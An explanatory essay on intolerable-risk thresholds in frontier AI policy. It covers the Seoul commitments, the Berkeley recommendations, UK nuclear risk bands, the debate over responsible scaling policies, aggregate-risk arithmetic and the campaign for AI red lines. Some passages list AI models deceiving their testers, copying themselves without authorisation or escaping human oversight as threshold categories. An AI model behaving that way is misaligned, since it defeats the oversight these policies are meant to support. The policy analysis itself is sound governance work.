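# Do intolerable-risk thresholds give permission for frontier AI development?

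## What an intolerable-risk threshold is

An intolerable-risk threshold is a limit on the danger that an artificial intelligence (AI) model may pose. Whoever set the threshold considers any risk beyond it too great for development or release to continue, unless the developer first brings the risk back down. Such thresholds apply to frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They formally entered AI policy in May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set them for their own models. Regulators and researchers have since worked on their own versions, and much of the debate concerns where the line should go. A more basic dispute is whether a rule against intolerable risk amounts to permission for every smaller risk.

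### What the line measures

"Risk" has a fairly narrow meaning in this literature. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In the paper's example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor uses it to acquire a biological weapon. Any release means accepting some level of risk, whether or not anyone has estimated it. Because risk is hard to estimate, people also set thresholds in terms of things that are easier to measure.

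The easiest threshold to use is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's page on *Article 51*. Crossing that number brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but doesn't require the developer to stop. The number doesn't track danger very closely, and it goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission, which can change it, had not committed to doing so. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve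 a closer look.

A capability threshold is a limit stated as something a model can do, such as giving workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers can test for this ability more reliably than they can estimate deaths. But the risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, what else they would need, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues are sympathetic to thresholds. Under the capability thresholds they describe, a risky activity "may go ahead" if the model lacks the capability, or if it has the capability and adequate safeguards are in place. This description already reads a little like the terms of a permit.

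A risk threshold states the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In the template Koessler and colleagues offer for AI, a system must not raise the chance that cybercriminals do X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries use specific values. Under US aviation rules, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

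Ideally, the two kinds of limit would work together. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much, then map the pathways from a model's abilities to actual harm. It would set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit, and identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back within it. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax, since a dangerous ability may do little damage if other obstacles stand in the way.

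Even a precise number means little unless it specifies which dangers it covers and over what period. The US aerospace industry once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each set at 30 in a million. The single limit that replaced them is 100 in a million, about their sum. A limit on harm within twelve months would not cover harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

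The choice of baseline may matter most. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that a model causes, and the size of that increase depends on what it is measured against. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each new release may add very little while the total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, so two companies that each find a small increase may be measuring different things.

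Most existing limits for AI are still capability thresholds, as the same review notes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses developers' policies on thresholds and safeguards, gave one policy 10% for expressing its risk tolerance in numbers. That policy counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no probability for either. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) cite California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which is based on events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage and also has no figure for likelihood. They conclude that threshold definitions remain largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. In practice, a risk tends to be called intolerable when a model has a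 certain capability but lacks certain safeguards.

### The promise made in Seoul

The UK government published the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the summit it held with South Korea. The 16 organisations originally listed included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and the government had added more by February 2025.

The second paragraph of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has companies set out thresholds for "severe risks posed by a model or system" which, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies must also monitor how close a model is to breaching them, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full text.

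The words "unless adequately mitigated" mean that the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, not to the risk the model would pose without them. Suppose two companies build models equally able to help someone make a nerve agent, but only one model has safeguards that reliably block such requests. That model may be under the threshold while the other is over it. So whether a model that passes a dangerous capability level should go on sale depends on how good its safeguards are.

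Under the fourth paragraph of the AGORA copy, companies are to have processes for developing and deploying models further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risk below the thresholds. This is the strongest promise in the document, but it is conditional, and the companies themselves assess whether the condition holds.

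Under the commitments, companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and should explain how external actors take part in assessing risk, "if at all". It should also be possible to tell whether a threshold has been breached. But the commitments don't set a level of risk. A company may base its threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which the model will be used, or a combination of these.

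### The Berkeley recommendations

At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds themselves before the next summit, in France. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offered them and the companies a starting point. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in February 2025.

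Its definition of intolerable risk is broad, covering severe harm to public safety and human rights, severe inequality and economic loss, and any "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm can come from deliberate misuse, system failures, an unintended chain of events, or failures that cascade or occur together. The definition includes no number and leaves much room for disagreement over which changes to a society's norms are unwelcome.

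The breadth was a deliberate change. A draft from November 2024 covered only capabilities that malicious users could exploit, which is roughly where company frameworks had put their attention. After workshops and other feedback, Raman and colleagues extended the scope to slower, society-wide damage. They settled on eight categories, which they call non-exhaustive:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
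- cyber attacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including sexual abuse material
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

A table in the paper lists at least one proposed threshold for each risk. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the threshold when it is substantially more useful for planning or carrying out an attack than existing sources, such as internet archives and technical manuals. A developer can test this before release by giving one group of people the model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each group gets. For socioeconomic disruption, the threshold is a system that can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations, such as a basic income, and leave large groups of people impoverished. No laboratory test could show whether a system meets this threshold, because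 the outcome depends on what employers and governments do after release, which the developer doesn't control.

Raman and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds low. They recommend placing the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves some margin before a "severe" one. If anyone can download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the developer cannot recall it, so for these models they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. A model's ability to copy itself might be a red line, an outcome to rule out altogether, but they would set the threshold several levels earlier.

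Raman and colleagues write that "not all thresholds warrant an immediate halt" and that some may instead call for stronger risk management. Their example is a novice who gains knowledge of CBRN weapons from a model. The risk might seem tolerable if the novice has almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but without reliable estimates, Raman and colleagues keep the threshold conservative anyway. Elsewhere they write that intolerable risks are absolute and that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. These positions are consistent only if the threshold is set short of the intolerable outcome, as an early warning. Readers who take the label literally will wrongly expect every breach to stop development.

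### The bands below the limit

Older industries rarely use only one threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which two thresholds divide risk into three bands. In the UK nuclear industry, they report, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. They give these figures per plant and year, while Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states them as one person's annual risk of death from radiation accidents at a site.

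The tolerable band lies between the two figures. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, which is different from accepting it as it stands. Operators in this band must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

| Band | Annual risk of death, member of the public | What the UK regulator looks for | What a rule with only the upper limit requires |
|---|---|---|---|
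| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | No operation, except where there is no alternative | Stop, or reduce the risk |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Proof that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Nothing |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | A credible case that the risk really is this low | Nothing |

The highest risk in the middle band is a hundred times the lowest. The ratio is the same for accidents that could kill 100 people or more, for which ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets the boundaries at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The regulator does much of its work in this middle band. According to ONR, most activities in the nuclear sector carry risks in this range, which it calls tolerable.

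Without the lower line, nothing distinguishes the two lower bands. If three plants exposed their neighbours to annual risks of death of 1 in 5,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5 million, a rule with only the upper limit would stop the first. It would treat the other two alike, although the second is 250 times as dangerous as the third, and would give neither operator a reason to make its plant safer.

The Seoul thresholds have this one-line form. The commitments also contain undertakings that apply whatever a model's risk, such as attacking one's own models to find weaknesses, sharing information and investing in cybersecurity, but none of these specifies how far developers should reduce a risk that is already under the limit. In the AGORA copy, the promise to keep looking for additional mitigations covers only those "needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". By contrast,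 the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Raman and colleagues quote, would have had developers state when they would stop for lack of safeguards, including safeguards for "appropriately mitigating risk that is below an unacceptable level".

The dispute over intolerable-risk thresholds starts from the difference between giving no instruction about a risk and permitting it. The permission objection is that naming only what is intolerable approves everything below it. Critics also object that limits written with future catastrophes in mind draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now. They object to self-certification too, in which the developer decides whether its own model meets the limit.

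## The objection that a limit approves every risk below it

The permission objection is older than frontier AI. Its parts come from a sociologist writing about pesticides, a law professor writing about risk regulation, and AI safety researchers who argued in 2023 over what to call a type of company policy. The objection could mean any of four things: that a limit logically permits every risk below it, that people will treat it as permission, that compliance will become a legal defence, or that developers will let risk rise to the limit. The first claim is false, but the other three don't depend on it.

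### From pesticides to algorithms

In *Risk Society* (1992), Ulrich Beck attacked the "acceptable level", the maximum amount of a poison that regulators allow in food, air or water. His example is a German decree on pesticide residues in food and tobacco. In his reading, the decree turned a principle people once took for granted, that they shouldn't poison one another, into a rule that they shouldn't poison one another completely. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it," he writes, and he calls acceptable levels "blank checks" to poison nature and people a bit.

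Beck grants that such levels may prevent the very worst, but he complains that once officials are debating how much poison to allow, nobody asks any longer whether to allow it. But on Beck's own account, the decision to allow some poison comes first, and the decree is needed only because of it. If the government scrapped the decree and farmers went on spraying, people would eat at least as much pesticide as before. Likewise, AI developers are at least as free to build a dangerous model without a threshold as with one.

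Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, makes a related argument about AI in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). In risk regulation, she argues, regulators typically assume that people will adopt a technology despite its harms. They measure the harms, reduce them, and largely accept the rest in exchange for economic and social benefits. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Regulators try to fix the technology so that people can use it, and give little attention to the possibility of not using it at all. This tendency is stronger when regulators impose fewer bans and rely less on central licensing.

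Kaminski was writing about AI laws and proposals in general, before anyone had promised thresholds at Seoul. Her description fits those thresholds only in part, because they come with a promise to stop, whereas the lighter rules she criticises rarely ban anything outright. Still, the Seoul wording treats a risk as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which is techno-correctionist in her sense. A developer that crosses a threshold may repair the model and carry on. The commitments don't name any capability that would be off limits no matter how well the model was repaired.

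### What follows from a prohibition

A threshold rule requires development to stop if the risk from a model is above a set limit. The rule doesn't imply that development may go on if the risk is below the limit, so the permission objection fails in its logical form. For example, a driver who keeps under the speed limit can still break the law by driving carelessly.

The inference holds only if no other rule forbids releasing the model. Philosophers distinguish weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which an authority grants. A single prohibition establishes neither. A developer whose model falls below T has no strong permission, because nobody has granted it. The developer may lack weak permission too, because another rule may forbid the same release. Finding out would require checking every other rule that applies to the model.

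The Seoul companies promised to go ahead "only if" they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. "Only if" means that staying below the thresholds is necessary but may not be enough. "If" alone would have made it sufficient, and the promise would then have given permission to proceed. Koessler and colleagues do use "if" alone to set out when a risky activity may go ahead under a capability threshold. Read strictly, that is a permission, although they also write that they don't want risk thresholds to be the only test.

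As logic, then, the objection fails against the Seoul text. But most people don't read rules as logicians do.

### What people take a limit to mean

Suppose a sign at a park gate bans dogs over 20 kilograms. Strictly, the wording leaves open whether smaller dogs may enter. But a visitor with a terrier will reasonably walk in, because people assume the sign would list any other ban that mattered. The park can correct that impression if someone thinks to add a line requiring all dogs to be on a lead.

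The standard vocabulary of thresholds encourages the same inference. Koessler and colleagues define risk thresholds as limits on the level of estimated risk that "is acceptable", and class them among "risk acceptance criteria". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes a threshold as the level above which someone must act and "below which risks may be accepted". If risks above the line are called "intolerable", readers will easily assume that all risks below it are "acceptable". This overlooks the risks in between, which British nuclear regulators call "tolerable" and which operators must keep working to reduce.

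Both teams are careful about this. Koessler and colleagues list other tests that a risk might have to pass, such as whether the operator uses the best available technology or whether the people affected have consented. Khlaaf and West take their definition from a discussion of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, and they object to who sets thresholds for AI, not to having them. The phrase "may be accepted" also leaves open whether anyone will accept the risk. Readers can easily miss these qualifications when the definition is quoted alone.

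A list's omissions may mislead people more than the limits it sets. Beck thought the gaps in the German decree were more dangerous than anything in it. Entire families of toxins were missing because they didn't legally count as pesticides. Assessing a new compound took three or four years, and until then companies could use it without restraint. People treated whatever the decree omitted as harmless. The equivalent for AI would be a dangerous ability that no developer has put on its list, or one that appears before anyone has built a test for it. Nobody has measured such a risk, so nobody can say it is below the limit, and it could be very large.

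### The dispute over "responsible scaling"

The best-documented argument about what a safety limit implies took place in autumn 2023. METR, a research group then called ARC Evals, had proposed that AI companies adopt "responsible scaling policies" (scaling means building ever more capable models). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. Anthropic had already published one. These policies were forerunners of the safety frameworks that companies later promised at Seoul.

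Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thought the name wrongly suggested that the speed of scaling is what matters most for acting responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. Habryka quoted a similar complaint from James Payor, who thought the name implied that "there's no reason to just stop".

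Habryka also objected to METR's definition. He argued that what a company can handle safely is a fact about the world, so the company can specify only what it believes or claims about it. He would have preferred "conditional pause commitments", in which companies state when they would stop and when they would resume. The conditions could be the same as in a responsible scaling policy, and only the suggested default would differ, so this is almost entirely an objection about communication. Greenblatt agreed that the name was misleading but didn't think this was so bad. He valued having a written policy that outsiders could criticize as inadequate.

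In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, agreed that the framing made a long halt seem out of the question. If a developer couldn't rule out a 1% risk of extinction, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling". But his main complaint was that the policies did too little to set thresholds. They listed dangerous capabilities without stating how likely or how severe a harm would have to be to count as unacceptable, so nobody could explain why a model that passed the tests was safe. Campos saw the goal of risk management as proving that risks are below acceptable levels, which requires defining those levels first. His view is nearly the opposite of Beck's, because he could accept a limit that gave permission if it came with numbers and a proper assessment.

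He also suggested that companies correct the false impression by renaming the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating at the top that nobody can show them to be sufficient.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, defended them in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), estimating that very good ones could cut the risk of catastrophe perhaps tenfold. But he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't being "responsible", and he worried that the word could create a false sense of security. He didn't regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, and METR had likewise written that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. One commenter on Christiano's post still objected that Anthropic's policy let the company keep scaling unless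 its own staff and trustees judged the risk of catastrophe high enough to stop.

All of them argued from the wording, and none offered evidence of what ministers or the public had taken the name to mean. The dispute therefore shows that informed readers could read these policies as giving permission, but not how many people did. It also suggests that a disclaimer further down the page may not be enough, since METR's warning about voluntary commitments was there from the start and readers still objected to what the title implied.

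### When compliance becomes a defence

Beck also anticipated the legal form of the objection, which is that a manufacturer that keeps to the acceptable levels has officially poisoned no one, whatever its food contains. Beck reports that investigators found children suffering surprisingly often from pseudo-croup, a swelling of the airways, at half the short-term level of sulphur dioxide that Germany allowed. Anyone who blamed the pollution for an illness could be told that the air had met the standard.

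Kaminski cites a clear American case of regulation barring claims for damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices overrode patients' claims under state law. The ruling depended on a clause in the federal statute on medical devices and on the regulator's approval of the particular device. American courts ordinarily treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company took care, but a jury may still find that it should have done more.

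A limit protects a company from liability only if lawmakers or judges give it that effect, and lawmakers can prevent this by stating in the law that compliance is no defence. A company's own voluntary threshold can't take away anyone's right to sue. It might still help the company in court as evidence of what careful developers do, especially if the whole industry has adopted similar thresholds.

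Kaminski thinks that shutting out lawsuits would be a loss because, besides compensating people, they reveal harms that the rules missed, and regulators can then improve the rules. If meeting the limit ended a developer's liability, regulators would lose one of the main ways of discovering that the limit was in the wrong place.

### Working up to the line

A single limit gives a developer below it no reason to make its model safer, and safeguards cost money and delay releases. A company with strong competitors therefore has a reason to let risk rise toward the limit, perhaps by shortening its tests or dropping a safeguard that the limit doesn't require. It could do this without believing that it has permission, as long as it sees that nobody will stop it.

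Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Estimating the risk from AI involves so much judgement that a company could get the result it wanted and still look rigorous. A model's estimated risk could then be just under the limit while its actual risk was well over it. Habryka had a similar fear about capability tests. People who endorsed a benchmark might find themselves committed to letting a company scale once it had learned to game that benchmark. Greenblatt was more confident that good tests for danger were possible, but he agreed that deciding when a company may move forward was "very tricky".

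A company may also stay well below a limit because it fears lawsuits or a damaged reputation, or wants a margin in case its estimates are wrong. Even if careful developers did drift upwards, the limit could still reduce the total risk by restraining the reckless ones. For example, five developers' models might carry annual risks of 1, 1, 1, 6 and 16 in 10,000, or 25 in all. If a regulator caps each at 4 and the three careful developers relax until they reach the cap, the total falls to 20. But if the five had started at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the same drift would double the total, from 10 to 20. The effect of a limit therefore depends on how reckless the worst developers were beforehand and how far the others let their standards slip, which only evidence about their conduct can settle.

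### Thirty models at the limit

A limit on each contribution doesn't limit the total. Beck illustrates this with a story about a gang of poisoners who ask a judge to acquit them because each gave the victim less than the acceptable dose.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that regulators allow each frontier model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Developers release thirty models, each exactly at the limit, and keep them all in use for ten years. That is 300 model-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

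1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26, or about 26%.

| Models in use | Limit | Annual risk per model | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 for each model | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 for each model | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 for each model | 1 in 1,000 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 for all models together | 1 in 30,000 | 1.0% |

The 26% depends on several assumptions, some of which favor the objection. Real models would not all be exactly at the limit, and developers retire old ones. If each model stayed in use for only two years, the figure would fall to about 6%. The risks may also overlap, since a terrorist who already has 29 capable models to choose from gains little from a thirtieth.

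Independence is doubtful too, since developers train their models in similar ways on similar data. If shared flaws meant that either all thirty models failed in a given year or none did, the ten-year chance of any failure would be only about 1%, but all thirty would fail at once. However the risks are linked, that chance can't exceed 30%, the sum of the separate risks.

That ceiling holds only if each model's estimate includes everything the model might contribute to, and it may not. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of open models working together outperformed a single model, and they warn that testing models one at a time may understate the risk. Beck made the same complaint about regulators who set a level for each chemical separately, although people took in all of them together and nobody knew how they interacted.

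If the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year applied to all frontier models combined, rather than to each one, the ten-year chance would stay at about 1% however many models there were. Thirty models with equal shares could each have a risk of at most 1 in 30,000 a year. To add a thirty-first, developers would have to make the others safer or retire one.

No developer could tell whether it was complying with a shared limit without knowing the risks of its rivals' models, so somebody would have to divide the limit among developers. Each company sets its own Seoul thresholds, and they apply to "a model or system" rather than to the combined risk from all developers. The combined limit for American rocket launches covers the total risk from three kinds of danger, but only within a single launch. Under ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, which Campos quotes against the scaling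 policies, organisations should consider "how combinations and sequences of multiple risks" will count. Raman and colleagues also want thresholds to deal with smaller harms that compound.

A total isn't enough by itself either, because it can hide who bears the risk. Beck describes German parents who found that officials had kept pollution readings within the acceptable range by averaging polluted neighbourhoods with wooded ones. The parents pointed out that the average wasn't what was making their children sick. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators therefore set two kinds of limit, one for an individual's risk of death and another for events that kill many people at once.

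The total risk depends on how much risk each model actually poses and how many models there are, whether one calls the limit for each model a permission or a minimum standard.

### Judging each model against the last

The total can climb even faster if the limit applies to the increase in risk from each new model. Suppose a regulator approves any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the most dangerous one on the market, and every developer uses the full allowance. Each approved model becomes the baseline for the next, so the limit rises with every release. After thirty releases, the newest model is about 17 times as dangerous as the original baseline (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). If the regulator had kept that original baseline, it would have rejected the second release for being 21% riskier.

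Raman and colleagues give this warning themselves, although they recommend thresholds based on "substantial" increases in risk. They write that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to "exponential growth in risk", and call the practice a "slippery slope". They are firmest about models with downloadable weights, which developers can't recall, so each one would raise the baseline for good. They still allow comparisons with other models, as long as these aren't the only comparisons made.

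It is sensible to consider what rivals have released, because holding back a model may prevent very little harm if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. But every developer can make this argument about the others. Koessler and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

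## The reply that thresholds are a minimum and not a permission

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold is a minimum requirement and grants no permission. Without a limit on risk, they argue, a company may already release almost any model, subject only to the general law on crime and negligence. A threshold prohibits the most dangerous of these releases and permits nothing new, because the safer ones were already allowed.

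Let P be the set of models that a developer may release before the limit exists, and L the set of models whose risk is within the limit. Once the limit exists, the developer may release only the models in both sets, P ∩ L. Every model in P ∩ L was already in P, so the limit can't have made any of them permissible.

This proof assumes that lawmakers add the limit to the existing rules. Suppose a state requires an inspector's approval for every frontier model, and a national law then replaces the inspectors with a single limit on catastrophic risk. Models that the inspectors would have refused can now go on sale, so the new law has granted a permission. Whether the comparison favours the defenders depends on what governments would otherwise have done. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano accepted that the alternative matters. He wrote that he had mostly seen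 people discuss voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action, and that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

Decades ago, British nuclear regulators had to explain how they could tolerate a risk without approving of it. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority for nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

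HSE wrote, "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." People who tolerate a risk live with it for its benefits, are confident that it is properly controlled, and see it as something to "keep under review and reduce still further if and as we can". People who accept a risk take it "pretty well as it is".

Toleration in this sense depends on more than the size of the risk, so meeting a threshold isn't enough. Imagine two plants that each expose their neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year. One operator keeps looking for improvements and makes them, while the other stopped looking years ago. Both plants are under the British limit of 1 in 10,000, but only the first operator is doing what HSE's definition requires.

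HSE's clearest example of a limit that is only a minimum standard is its approach to lead, asbestos and radioactive materials. The regulator sets a level of exposure that is "just tolerable" and that no employer may exceed. The law also requires each employer to reduce exposure further, as far as is reasonably practicable, and "not just to stick at the level". An employer would break the law by keeping workers at the asbestos limit when a cheap extractor fan would halve their exposure.

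But HSE's scheme did give permission, with conditions. HSE wrote that an activity below the intolerable level "is allowed to take place" provided that the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Nuclear operators also needed a licence before they could start building. AI developers who use the word "intolerable" without those conditions have adopted only part of the British scheme.

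HSE also thought that the people who have to bear a risk, and not only experts, should help make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable. A company that sets its own threshold is deciding how much risk other people will bear.

### Lists that their authors call incomplete

Several advocates of AI thresholds and red lines have said outright that they don't mean to approve whatever their proposals leave out. Raman and colleagues call thresholds "one component in enabling AI safety" and add that each threshold they propose covers only some of the dangers in its category. Under deception, for example, they suggest a limit for models that mislead their testers, and say that other limits would have to address lasting false beliefs and political polarisation.

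Raman and colleagues also write that "small capability lifts should not be merely ignored". A developer that finds a small gain, such as a 10% improvement in the accuracy of a model's answers about weapons, should search more widely for related dangers, and should invest in safeguards before the gain becomes substantial. They don't want to set the threshold at the smallest gain that a test can detect, because developers would then have a reason to avoid building sensitive tests. This practical reason for leaving a gap between detectable and intolerable risk doesn't depend on the risks in the gap being harmless.

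They even suggest that regulators forbid some uses of models that are well under the threshold. A model with a very low risk of leaking private data might still be unsuitable for handling medical or voter records, although other sectors could use it. If regulators followed this advice, a hospital couldn't defend using a model by pointing out that it was below the threshold.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (March 2025), nine members of its council on the future of AI take a similar position on red lines, such as bans on AI systems copying themselves without authorisation or breaking into computers. They say such lines are "not intended to be exhaustive" and offer them as a "starting point". They stress that listing a line doesn't mean they want it in law.

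Their criteria help explain why any such list will be short. Ideally, the forbidden behaviour should be clearly defined, obviously unacceptable, and wrong in every country and context. Many real harms fail at least one of these tests. Discrimination is on the list, but the groups the law protects differ between countries. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because its usefulness depends on what the user already knows. So a behaviour's absence from a list of red lines is poor evidence that anyone considers it safe. The drafters may have been unable to define it, or governments may have disagreed about it.

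### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent campaign for such prohibitions, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The non-profits French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

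The campaign's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This is stricter than the Seoul wording, under which adequate safeguards can make a severe risk tolerable. But the FAQ's examples are less absolute than its definition. They would prohibit AI systems that can replicate themselves "without explicit human authorization", and weapons that kill without "meaningful human control". A developer or an army could comply by adding the required supervision, much as developers can add safeguards under the Seoul commitments.

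The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. It describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A companion post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), calls them "a crucial minimum baseline" and "not a complete solution for all AI risks".

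A lowest common denominator is a weak basis for inferring approval. Suppose three governments draw up lists of what they want to ban:

| Government | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance | Deepfakes of real people | Social scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| B | Ban | Ban | No ban | Ban |
| C | Ban | No ban | Ban | Ban |

If the three governments' treaty bans only what all three want banned, it will ban only autonomous weapons, even though two of the three want to ban each of the other practices, including mass surveillance. Anyone who took the treaty as approval of mass surveillance would be wrong about two of the three governments that signed it.

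Some of the FAQ's suggestions would create duties for systems that cross no red line. Developers of AI for children would have to assess its effect on children's rights before release and monitor it afterwards, because the harm may build up unnoticed. National regulators would license advanced systems and require safety audits. But the FAQ warns that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views, and the Call, which is what people signed, asks only for the red lines and their enforcement.

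Governments haven't yet agreed on even this minimum. On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A treaty without the United States wouldn't bind the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Defenders of the thresholds can fairly say that risks above the proposed lines are more urgent than any permission the lines might imply.

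### Agreeing on the extreme cases

The campaign asks for so little partly because its organisers think governments might agree to it. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who argued at the launch that countries unable to agree on what they want from AI must at least agree on what it should never do.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the first scaling policies, made a fuller version of this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The user might have a college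 education, six months and $50,000, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave such a person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, the developer would have to stop users from getting the advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

People can support this commitment without agreeing on when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will. If it arrives soon, the safeguards will too, and people who doubt that it will ever exist expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

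A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a developer's models reach the dangerous capability, B the benefit of the safeguards if they do (after subtracting their cost), and t the cost of testing. The commitment is worth making if

p × B > t.

Suppose B is $10 billion and t is $20 million. Someone who puts p at 50% expects a net gain of about $5 billion, and someone who puts it at 1% still expects a gain of $80 million. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 50, but both should sign. Only someone who puts p below 0.2% has a reason to refuse.

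The calculation depends on everyone agreeing that B is large. They can agree fairly easily about a weapon that could kill thousands. For a model that makes fraudulent emails slightly more convincing, some people will think the safeguards are worthwhile and others will think they are more of a burden than the fraud. B is then positive for one group and negative for the other, and no estimate of p will resolve their disagreement. A commitment that all of them can sign will therefore cover only extreme cases. It leaves out lesser harms because the signatories disagree about them, so the omission doesn't mean they have jointly approved those harms.

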